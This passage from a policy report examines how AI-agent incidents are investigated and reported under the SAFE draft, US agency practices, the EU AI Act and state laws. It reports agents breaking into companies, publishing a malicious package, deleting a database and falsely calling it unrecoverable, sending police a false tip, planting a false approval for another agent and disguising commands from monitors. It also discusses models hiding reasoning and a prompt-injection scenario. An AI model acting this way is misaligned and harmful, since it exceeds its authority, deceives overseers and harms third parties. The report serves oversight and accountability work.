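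A missing harness log would also hide whether a filter checked the email. If one did and let the email through, Microsoft needed a better filter; otherwise, it needed to apply one. Ezell and colleagues also ask for the change log of Microsoft's fix, which would help show whether the fix covers similar emails or only this one.

### How far to trust reasoning text

Reasoning text can be excellent evidence. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that it often reveals an agent's intent before any action does. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning text contained its plan to cheat on a test. They also cite a finding that penalising such text in training can teach models to hide their plans while still carrying them out, so a developer's training methods affect how reliable its logs are as evidence.

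Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways a model's chain of thought can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all three. The model may settle on an answer first and then write a justification for it. It may need to write something to reach the answer, even though the words don't match the underlying computation. Or it may encode its real reasoning in word choices that look innocent.

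*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models. On simple sentiment and maths questions, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for general-purpose models. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons at length before answering, 54% of the steps were necessary on the maths questions. This is limited evidence about agents, because a sentence can be both accurate and redundant, and a short question is very different from a run of a thousand actions.

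Davies and Bearman report that newer models show unfaithful reasoning less often in Anthropic's own tests. But OpenAI has disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" for GPT-6 Astra, so its reasoning text is less useful for catching misbehaviour. Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning, so finding no harmful plan in its reasoning text is weaker evidence that it had none. A report that relies on reasoning text should therefore link to the developer's latest faithfulness results for that exact model.

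Ezell and colleagues partly address the problem of unfaithful text by proposing that investigators get enough access to re-run the model and study what drives its behaviour. Anthropic did this for three of its break-ins, and the reasoning text was a better guide to some than to others.

- **Opus 4.7** wrote that its target was a real company but in scope, because it was reachable and had the right name. The replays supported this account, because an explicit ban stopped the agent.
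- **Mythos 5** wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Just before it committed to publishing the malicious package, Anthropic added signs that they were real. The share of replays in which it admitted that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took out-of-bounds actions in about 45%, much as before. Its stated belief therefore doesn't explain its behaviour well.
- **The research model** stopped its attack within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. When Anthropic inserted a sentence into its reasoning saying that the environment was real, it stopped in all of them, and when the sentence said the environment was simulated, it stopped in none. This shows that the text can steer the model, though not that the model writes down everything that matters.

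In the framework's terms, Anthropic's July account of the Mythos 5 incident described an error of understanding. Its September account also cited biased reasoning and a willingness to cause harm to finish the task, which are partly failures of decision-making. A cause field, like a motive field, should therefore include the date of the entry and the evidence for it, including any tests that re-ran the model. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* describes a classification scheme that marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", and these labels would be a useful addition to the field.

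Replays aren't conclusive either, and Anthropic still trusts reasoning text and follow-up questions more than replays because researchers have more experience interpreting them. But the wording of a question can change the answer. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to one follow-up question, and in 27% when the question was described as a private note. If investigators ask an agent why it did something, the report should quote the question.

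System factors may remain unknown even with full access. METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish how an agent's motives arose from its training and deployment, according to The Decoder. But when Anthropic searched its own training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found no single root cause, so "not established" would be an honest entry for system factors in that case.

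Davies and Bearman would give the full reasoning text only to qualified outsiders such as evaluators and governments. They have good reasons: competitors could train their models on the text, and it sometimes contains dangerous information. Readers of the public version still need to know whether they are reading the model's own words. In its Hugging Face report, METR puts paraphrases in curly brackets and marks passages whose meaning it is unsure of. In another case, Davies and Bearman report, OpenAI published plain-language interpretations next to the original text, presumably because the original was hard to read. An incident form should likewise label each excerpt as verbatim, paraphrased or interpreted.

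### Private data in the logs

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. They also propose keeping logs longer where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can use a customer's shopping accounts. This makes sense for investigators, but these are also the logs customers would least want a company to store.

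*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that anonymised identifiers help only partly, because attackers can sometimes recover the hidden information. Some approved business customers have agreements under which OpenAI or Anthropic stores none of their data by default. The paper accepts that a full investigation may then be impossible, but suggests that strict eligibility rules for such agreements could reduce misuse. An incident report should state whether such an agreement applied, because the agreement would explain why the developer has no log.

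Extending the retention period doesn't help with incidents that surface after the log has expired. A compromise would be to keep a small record of tool calls, permissions and versions for much longer than the full text of conversations. This record could show that an incident had happened and whom to warn, though it would not explain the agent's reasoning.

### Causes inside the organisation

The framework's largest gap is the organisation around the agent. Ezell and colleagues cite the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, an aviation scheme with four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. Their own framework has no clear counterpart to the first two. They say their list is incomplete, but they mention only missing factors that are specific to one field or may emerge later.

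For the Hugging Face attack, the framework could record the model's persistence as a system factor, the shared server and impossible tasks as contextual factors, and the agents' choice to continue out of bounds as a cognitive error. It has no obvious place for the on-call staff's advice on 27 June that the run could continue, or for OpenAI's decision to resume the evaluations on 7 July. A different decision on either date might have prevented the attack.

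*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring agents, adopts the three factor types but adds that aviation investigators almost always study the organisational decisions behind a technical failure, such as those about maintenance schedules and training. For AI, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends keeping records of safeguards, oversight, assumptions about risk, and the routes for approving or escalating decisions.

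Investigators could also use an established method called CAST, in which they map who or what controls each part of a system and then look for the controls that failed. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that investigators have applied CAST to the Boeing 737 Max and Fukushima accidents, and that a company that already had such a map could start an investigation quickly. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), however, treats the method's value for AI as an open question and warns that a more detailed map makes it easier to mistake a system that passed the analysis for a safe one.

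A report can include organisational causes without a complete map. For each warning or decision that could have changed the outcome, it should record who was responsible, what they knew and what they decided. According to TechSpot, Anthropic called its break-ins a "failure of operational security". A field for who should have checked the internet connection would require Anthropic and Irregular each to name a role or enter "not established".

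## Two templates from 2026: the SAFE draft and the US agencies' key practices

After the summer's incidents, two groups drew up voluntary rules for what a company should keep and report when an agent acts outside its limits. On 4 August 2026, members of an industry coalition, the Open Secure AI Alliance, published a draft for a reporting system called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). On 16 October, the US standards body NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for organisations that train and test agents. The two schemes would count some of the same events differently.

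### An exchange modelled on aviation

Nvidia announced the alliance in July, days after the attack on Hugging Face. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs it. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the SAFE draft with other members, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Their model is NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes voluntary, confidential reports and looks for lessons the whole industry can use.

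SAFE would likewise collect confidential reports, look for failures that recur across companies, and publish recommendations, including reusable tests and detection rules. For example, after the first break-in that happened because a fictional target shared a real company's name, SAFE could have published a simple name check for other laboratories to run.

Companies would join voluntarily, but members would have to report certain events. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) lists three kinds: an AI system accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a production target after the AI's operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised. Because the last kind depends on what the operator's staff suspected, it could cover a run they allowed to continue despite an alert, even if the agent never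 gained access.

This list is mainly about security. It clearly covers the attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic's break-ins. It probably doesn't cover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, because the tip form was open to the public. It probably also doesn't cover the deletion of Lemkin's database, because the agent destroyed data without disclosing any. Members would also report certain near misses, and the value of the exchange will depend heavily on which ones.

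The SAFE draft states, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." Under the draft, an agent's belief that its environment was simulated may explain an incident but doesn't remove the duty to report it. Five days earlier, Anthropic had given that belief as an explanation for its break-ins, and in September it withdrew part of the explanation. Under SAFE's rule, the withdrawal would not have affected whether Anthropic had to report.

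Members would preserve prompts, traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*, a company blog post, adds human interventions to the list. These records cover most of what an investigator needs to establish an agent's authority, except the authorised scope. A prompt shows only what the operator told the agent, so a member would also need to keep something written before the run, such as the test plan, to show what the operator meant.

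Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the harness is like an aircraft's flight recorder because it can see everything the agent does. This is roughly true of tool calls, but the harness can't see their effects on other people's machines, such as those that ran Mythos 5's malicious package, so investigators would also need the affected parties' logs.

SAFE's reviews would examine the whole system around an agent. The table lists the layers that the Linux Foundation names, with an example of each from Anthropic's break-ins.

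| Layer | What a review could examine |
|---|---|
| Models | Mythos 5 read signs of real systems in ways that let it carry on |
| Safeguards | Anthropic ran the tests without its usual classifiers |
| Tools | The command for giving up failed |
| Runtime environments | The test machines had an open internet connection |
| Monitoring | A transcript monitor, tested afterwards, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions |
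| Human operations | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection until July |
| Supply chain | Irregular built the environments, and the malicious package spread through PyPI |

The human operations layer fills the main gap in Ezell and colleagues' framework. In a review of the Hugging Face attack, that layer would include the on-call staff's advice on 27 June that the run could continue.

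### SAFE's deadlines and its missing members

SAFE would give each audience its own deadline. The steps below come from Axios and Cybersecurity Dive. The last column applies the deadlines to the incident in which an OpenAI model used an exposed key and then invented earnings figures. It assumes that each deadline runs from 25 May, the day OpenAI found the incident.

| Step | Deadline | Exposed-key case |
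|---|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible | At once |
| Notify customers of a credible data exposure | 72 hours | 28 May, if the incident exposed customers' data |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days | 29 May |
| Publish a preliminary factual report | 30 days | 24 June |
| Provide an update on repairs | 90 days | 23 August |

OpenAI published the case on 16 September, 12 weeks after the deadline for a preliminary report. But its announcement about Hugging Face came the day after it identified its agents as the attackers, well within all the deadlines.

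The 30-day deadline would be most useful for complex cases involving third parties, for which OpenAI's own framework sets no fixed date. But members would publish only "when appropriate", as Axios puts it, and Cybersecurity Dive quotes an exception for "security, legal and investigative constraints". A company could delay for a long time on those grounds. The confidential report due within four business days may therefore matter more, because it would give someone outside the company the basic facts while the investigation continues.

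If the deadlines run from discovery, a company that takes three months to notice an incident and then reports it within four business days would still comply.

SAFE is still a proposal. @IT's *「AIエージェントはモデルだけじゃない」 NVIDIAらが説く“エージェント防御”の勘所と共有の仕組み*, a Japanese article from 9 September, describes it as a draft open for comment. In October, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, responded to the suggestion that the alliance was only symbolic. He pointed to the number of participants and said that hundreds more companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026).

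According to the same article, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI are not members. TechRadar counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents in training or testing that laboratories disclosed between July and October. All of them come from these four companies. Unless the four join or report voluntarily, SAFE will lack the reports it could learn most from. Members could still report what those companies' agents did to them, as Hugging Face could have done in July. The draft also has no safe harbour (legal protection for those who report), so companies outside the alliance have little reason to hurry.

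### Ten practices for laboratories

The agencies' document uses an unusual term for AI. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that a recent executive order tells agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (SI) in official communications and non-statutory documents. iXBT gives the order's number as 14434. Elsewhere, "superintelligence" usually means a system far more capable than any person. NIST held its May workshop on "AI Incident Management", but its report on the workshop calls the subject "SI Incident Management". A registry should treat "AI" and "SI" as synonyms, or searches will miss records.

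The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. CISA is thinking particularly of unreleased systems with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. This description fits the conditions at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI well. The agencies say that companies using agents may also apply the practices.

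An article in the National Law Review by Frances Green, a lawyer who contributes to NIST's AI consortium, describes all ten. The table gives examples from each stage.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Staff and procedures | Give agents only the access they need; score severity; open a channel for outsiders' reports |
| Detect | 3. Monitor agents; 4. Test and protect the monitors | Set decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits; keep logs out of agents' reach |
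| Respond | 5. Keep and analyse evidence; 6. Stop the activity | Save rejected tool calls; pause similar agents; revoke credentials |
| Recover | 7. Verify containment before restarting | Replay the incident against the new controls |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Share timelines and transcripts with the victim's responders |

Little of this is new to security teams, and iXBT describes the document as a checklist of existing methods. The definitions are new. A "control incident" is one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Those policies may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to set the scope of the task or to keep people in charge. A "near-miss" is an event that didn't become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent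 risk of one.

The word "implicit" matters because none of Anthropic's prompts stated which systems were in scope. Without that word, a company in the same position could argue that its agent had broken no rule. Under the agencies' definition, an exercise against a fictional company implies that real companies are off limits.

"Significant" is harder to apply. An Anthropic model filed 20 visa applications on a live government site, uninstructed and beyond the scope of its task, but the State Department processed none of them. One company might call this a control incident and another a near miss. A registry could limit such disagreements by recording the facts behind the judgement, such as the number of submissions and what happened to them.

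The agencies' definition also covers harms outside cybersecurity. In a conventional cybersecurity incident, a computer system or its information is the target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. Their examples include sending messages to outside parties, making payments and controlling physical equipment, all without authorisation. The Philadelphia tip and the payment from a cryptocurrency wallet would therefore fit the US definition more easily than they would fit SAFE's list.

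### Evidence for a second run

The agencies ask laboratories to preserve, as far as an investigation needs them, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), checkpoints (intermediate copies saved during training) and the environments in which the agent ran. They also ask for sandbox and network logs, rejected actions, and time-stamped logs that agents can't easily alter. These logs should be enough to reconstruct each agent's actions, tool calls and reasoning text.

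SAFE's evidence list is better for establishing who acted and with what access, while the agencies' list is better for rerunning the model. Anthropic could replay its break-ins because it still had the models. OpenAI believes that training reinforced its main attacking model's habit of improvising message boards. Checkpoints would be especially useful for testing this, because investigators could give the same task to copies of the model saved before and after that part of the training, if OpenAI kept them.

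Most companies that use agents can't preserve the model weights, because the developer has them. These companies can record the exact model version and ask the developer to keep it available. A common format should therefore identify who holds each piece of evidence, so that a company isn't faulted for not saving something it never had.

The agencies also want people to verify the key facts, and they want models from a different family to cross-check the analysis. METR, for example, used GPT-5.6 Sol to label transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. That model had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents, and METR couldn't rule out that it had slanted the analysis. A report that uses AI analysis should name the model that did the analysis and the model that checked it.

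Green advises companies to reconcile the evidence list with their privacy obligations and retention schedules before an incident happens. She also recommends running investigations under a lawyer's direction, where appropriate, so that companies can keep the results confidential in court. The agencies, however, want laboratories to share timelines and transcripts with victims. A company that follows both pieces of advice will need to separate the factual record from its lawyers' analysis at the start.

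### Conditions for restarting

The seventh practice sets out what an organisation should do before its agents run again:

- rebuild from verified copies of the weights, harness code, software environment and tool settings
- patch or report every vulnerability the agent exploited
- check that monitors, logs, network restrictions, permission limits and shutdown mechanisms work
- show that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it
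- record the decision to restart and the remaining risk that the organisation accepts

Senior leaders must also be satisfied with the risk. OpenAI's restart on 7 July would probably have met only part of this list. Responders had rebuilt the shared server, but replaying the agents' takeover might have shown that the agents could still reach the internet through that server.

Weights are harder to verify than a server. An engineer can confirm that a copy is intact, but an intact copy will still have any bad behaviour the model learned in training. The restart record should therefore have separate fields for whether anyone checked the files for tampering and whether anyone tested the model's behaviour.

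For incidents during training, the agencies add a condition called "training-safe recovery": the recovery procedure should neither reinforce the behaviour that led to the incident nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. Penalising reasoning text that mentions breaking out could make misbehaviour harder to detect, because the model may learn to hide its plans. Returning to an earlier checkpoint may be safer, if the laboratory can find one from before the behaviour developed.

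### Whom the laboratory tells

The agencies want laboratories to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, even those who were not the final target. In the Hugging Face attack, this would include the Modal customer whose sandbox the agents broke into. The agencies also want lessons shared with the other companies that help build and run the agent, such as model developers and evaluation providers. Anthropic's notice to Irregular shows the benefit, because Irregular soon afterwards alerted OpenAI to a similar case.

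The US agencies' key practices recommend that laboratories voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to AI centres at NIST and the NSA, after making any reports the law requires. The voluntary reports should explain the unsanctioned actions and any damage to systems. Under SAFE, governments would take part only as "non-controlling observers". Some companies may prefer SAFE for that reason, especially foreign ones that don't want to send incident details to a US intelligence agency.

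The agencies recommend sharing details with the public where appropriate and "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA. This is weaker than SAFE's 30-day deadline because nobody can say when a company is late, but it could also mean earlier publication for a simple case. A company could combine the two by publishing as soon as it can, and within 30 days at the latest.

### A planted instruction, counted two ways

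Suppose a company's purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page, follows an instruction that an attacker has hidden there, and sends the company's price list to an outside address. Under SAFE, the company must report this because an AI system has breached confidential information, regardless of the agent's intent.

Under the US definition, this is not a control incident. An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. The attacker directed this action, so it counts as instructed. The same applies to a model that someone deliberately trained with a hidden trigger (a backdoor).

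This exclusion makes sense because the agencies want to know when an agent departs from its mandate on its own, and including every successful attack would make those cases harder to see. The remedies also differ, since an attack calls for better filters and clearer labels on outside text. In the US system, the price list incident is still an ordinary cybersecurity incident, and any reporting duties for those still apply.

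The choice can still change the totals a great deal. If a company had 20 leaks in a year, 15 caused by planted instructions and five by agents acting on their own, the total would be 20 under SAFE and five under the US definition. If better filters prevented ten of the planted-instruction leaks the next year, the SAFE total would fall by half and the US total would stay the same. Comparing one company's SAFE total with another's control incidents could easily make the safer company look more dangerous.

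Neither scheme is simply broader than the other, as the table shows. The entries are judgements based on the published definitions.

| Event | Reportable under SAFE | Control incident under the US definition |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent leaks a price list after a planted instruction | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| Claude models break into real companies during tests | Yes | Yes |
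| Replit's agent deletes a database during a freeze | Probably not | Yes, though the practices are mainly for training and testing |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | Probably not | Yes, if significant |
| OpenAI's model pays from a wallet the testers had not provided | Depends on whose wallet and systems it used | Yes, if significant |

The definitions also differ in how soon a company can apply them. A company can usually tell within hours that confidential data has leaked, but it may need weeks to find out whether anyone planted an instruction, and by then the web page may have changed. An event could therefore be included in the US count as a control incident and removed later, or left out at first and added later. Companies would also have some reason to look harder for a planted instruction than for a fault in their own agent, because finding a planted instruction removes the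 event from the count.

That matters more if others adopt the definition, and Green expects it to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. An insurer that asked the imaginary company only for its control incidents would learn of five of the 20 leaks.

Agents that instruct one another are the hardest case. If another agent can be an "adversarial source", then the Hugging Face attackers that took assignments from other agents were acting on instructions. The attack as a whole would still qualify, because some agents must have gone out of bounds without being told to, but far fewer agents could be counted as responsible.

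The problem gets worse when the agents belong to different companies. In AISI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. The token contained no instruction, so using it was uninstructed. Mythos 5 also left the next AI agent a message that a code change was approved. If an agent from another company had relied on the message and merged the code, that company could call the merge instructed, although no person had instructed it.

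A common format can record the source of the instruction in a separate field, without settling the dispute. The values could be "operator", "outside attacker", "another agent", "none found" and "not established", each with its evidence and date. "None found" should be available only to investigators who still have the material the agent read. A count under SAFE could then include every qualifying event, the US agencies could count only those they regard as uninstructed, and a researcher could compare the two totals.

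### Victims and identity logs

Mitiga's co-founder objects in TechRadar that the agencies wrote for laboratories and neglected the organisations that laboratories' agents attack. By his count, about half of the roughly 30 disclosed cases reached an outside party, and none of the victims he lists was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also objects to the exclusion of planted instructions, and to the absence of identity from the agencies' list of what to monitor, meaning the accounts, tokens and access grants through which an agent acts. Mitiga is a security vendor and stands to gain if companies monitor their own systems more closely.

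The complaint about victims is only partly fair. The eighth practice covers notifying them, and the agencies also want laboratories to share timelines and transcripts and to set up a channel for outside reports. That channel could have helped Hugging Face, which discovered the attack before OpenAI did but didn't know whose agents were responsible. The practices lack advice for the victim's own staff, such as which logs to save when a laboratory calls. Existing guidance on intrusions covers some of this, and the TechRadar piece itself advises victims to report an agent's break-in as an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

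The text supports him more strongly on identity. He and Green list the same four layers for monitoring: model, harness, host and network. Identity is not among them, though it appears elsewhere in the document. The agencies tell laboratories to limit access, revoke the credentials an agent has used and check permission limits before a restart, and ExecutiveGov notes that they refer readers to a separate report on protecting identity tokens. But these instructions are for controlling access, and a laboratory could follow them all without recording which account made each call.

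Victims need the identity log most. If an agent enters a company's database with a valid key, the network log may show an ordinary connection, while the identity log shows which key the agent used and what else that key opened. The laboratory's transcript may identify the same key, which would let the company and the laboratory match their accounts of the incident and look for access that neither has revoked. SAFE's evidence list includes identities and credentials, so a company could fill this gap by using both SAFE's list and the agencies'.

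### What NIST plans to revise

NIST's Internal Report 8621, published in November 2026, summarises the May workshop and sets out the agency's next steps. The main task is to adapt SP 800-61, its general guide to incident response, last revised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025). NIST's workshop slides, *AI Incident Management*, proposed two lines of work, one on attacks against AI and one on misuse and malfunction. The planned Part A and possible Part B of the new guide follow that division.

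The purchasing agent that obeyed a planted instruction would belong in Part A. The ten practices already cover a laboratory's agent that breaks out of a test on its own. An agent in a commercial product that does something similar without an attacker, such as deleting a customer's database, would fall under Part B, which NIST has not yet committed to writing. Companies with such products can use some of the ten practices, but much of the advice on checkpoints and training will be useless to them.

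Workshop participants wanted monitoring of an agent's reasoning, because network and identity monitoring can miss planted instructions and changes in a model's behaviour. They also said that isolating one machine may not stop an agent that works through several connected services, according to ExecutiveGov. They proposed containing the agent by its authorisations instead, cutting off its access everywhere it has any. A report would then need to list every service the agent could still reach when containment began.

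MeriTalk reports that NIST may also update SP 800-92, its log management guide, to cover model lifecycle events, the origin of data and evidence for investigations. The update would be a natural place to add the missing identity records. Participants also raised the conflict between preserving prompts and tool calls and protecting the private information in them, so the update would need to address how long to keep each kind of record and who can read it.

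NIST plans to gather further advice through a "community of interest" that will exchange lessons and run practice exercises. A separate task group will discuss monitoring and containment. Its members are organisations that develop and test capable agents, and they commented on the ten practices. NIST has set no deadlines for the planned documents.

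## What the law already asks for

SAFE and the US agencies' practices are voluntary, but some companies already have a legal duty to report AI incidents. The duty usually applies only when the harm is serious, such as a death or the loss of a power grid, so an agent that breaks into a company without causing lasting damage can fall below the threshold. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California's position is that even the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold in its AI safety law.

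### Article 73 and its new dates

Many of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score credit or help run critical infrastructure. Article 73 requires the provider of such a system, usually its developer, to report serious incidents, in most cases to the authorities of the country where they happened.

A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four harms: death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report the incident within 15 days of when it or the company using the system becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical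 infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which harms people's shared interests in several EU countries. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the National Law Review. The current text of Article 73 has no marked changes, but it covers only high-risk systems, so providers will probably have nothing to report under it before December 2027.

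Article 73 does not list the fields of a report. The European Commission's draft template has five sections, including administrative information and system data, according to OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents*. The Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction, which would fit an agent that acts outside its scope. But the provider has no duty to report that behaviour unless it leads to one of the four harms.

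The reporting deadline can depend on whether lost data is recoverable. The draft guidance treats the loss of essential records, such as patient data, as irreversible if nobody can reliably restore or reconstruct them. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that his database could not be recovered. If an agent wiped patient records and made the same false claim, the provider might not know within two days whether the loss was permanent. The draft addresses this with an initial report, filed while the provider is still finding out.

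The two-day rule may apply less often than it seems to. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* explains that in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, such as critical infrastructure under the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive, Article 73 would cover only violations of fundamental rights. A report on an agent that shut down a water company would follow cybersecurity rules, which were not written for AI agents.

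Article 73 also protects evidence. Until it has informed the authorities, a provider may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. The draft's examples include software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. A similar rule could have applied when OpenAI rebuilt its shared server in July. The draft has no explicit exception for emergency containment, such as shutting down an agent that is still inside someone else's system. But the provider only has to inform the authorities, not wait for permission, so a short message should be enough.

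### The EU code for general-purpose models

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties but did not postpone this one. Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and its ninth commitment covers incidents.

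act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine things a provider must report, to the best of its knowledge. The first report contains seven:

- start and end dates
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events
- the model involved
- the evidence of the model's involvement
- the provider's response
- any action it recommends to the authorities

The other two are a root cause analysis and any related patterns, such as data on near misses. The provider can add these later. It must send updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

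This staging addresses a complaint from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that reports will be premature and unreliable if deadlines assume a finished root cause analysis. Under the code, a provider can report a break-in within days and take longer to explain it.

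The Commission published a template with matching fields on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal points out that the template has no clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Because the process produces several versions of a report, a reader could mistake an early guess for the final finding.

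Providers may group similar incidents if they meet the deadline for the earliest one, which would suit an attack by hundreds of agents. They must keep their incident documentation for at least five years. The underlying log may still be lost, because a provider can document only what exists when it discovers the incident.

The Commission does not consider a report an admission of wrongdoing. This position is not a safe harbour, and act legal leaves open whether it will hold in practice.

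### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025) applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) uses the same definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act's final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

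Both laws require developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four things:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" causes harm, where the risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury
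- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the fourth kind can occur without physical injury or enormous damage, and it depends on what the agent did to its developer, not to anyone else.

The Hugging Face attack may have come closer to the fourth kind than California's answer suggests, because some agents disguised their commands in the transcripts. The exception for tests probably wouldn't apply, since OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking, not deception of OpenAI. The state's conclusion is still defensible, because the known cases were small trials with no reported effect on OpenAI's monitoring, and a regulator would also need evidence of increased catastrophic risk.

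The reporting forms must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The last item shows that the requirement can apply to unreleased models.

California allows 15 days from the discovery of the incident. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe it has. The second trigger could matter a great deal in a case like OpenAI's, where on-call staff knew about the agents' message board on 27 June but leaders didn't grasp its significance. If such a case qualified, New York could argue that the 72 hours began when staff had the facts, even if nobody had yet concluded that an incident had occurred. Both states also set a 24-hour limit for telling a suitable authority, such as the police, about an imminent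 risk of death or serious injury.

New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. "Large" means annual revenue above $500 million, so a first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Members of the public can report too, and California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to a confidential portal for both groups on its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. The office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. Developers may amend a report when they learn more but don't have to, so corrections like those OpenAI made to its Hugging Face account would be optional.

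The reports are exempt from California's public records law, as the text on Counsel Stack shows. The office will instead publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. Few companies train models this large, so even an anonymised entry may be easy to trace, and the offices may publish very little detail as a result.

### The US cyber route

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, released a revised incident form on 9 November 2026. Its questions cover whether an incident involved malware, social engineering (tricking people), hacking techniques or an insider threat. It also describes activity using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques. Only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA for now, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anyone else can file voluntarily, and CISA estimates a report takes 30 minutes to prepare, according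 to Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*.

ATT&CK is a good way to describe what agents did inside Hugging Face, where they used stolen keys and worked their way up to administrator access. CISA hopes consistent terms will reveal when attacks on different organisations are connected. That could help when several companies' models may have attacked the same target, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's may have done with one website.

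The terms fit much less well when an agent stays within its permissions but exceeds its authorised scope. If the shop's agent refunds a television, there is no malware, nobody has tricked anyone, and the account works as configured. "Insider threat" is the nearest category, but it usually suggests a malicious or careless employee. ATT&CK covers what an adversary does, so it has no natural place to record what the operator meant the agent to do.

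The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will impose a broader duty. Certain infrastructure organisations will have to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours of reasonably believing they have occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026 and was still pending in November. CISA hasn't said whether organisations will use the new form for these reports.

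### Deadlines and fields side by side

| Instrument | Who reports, and to whom | Deadline | Required contents | Permissions, tools, timeline and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
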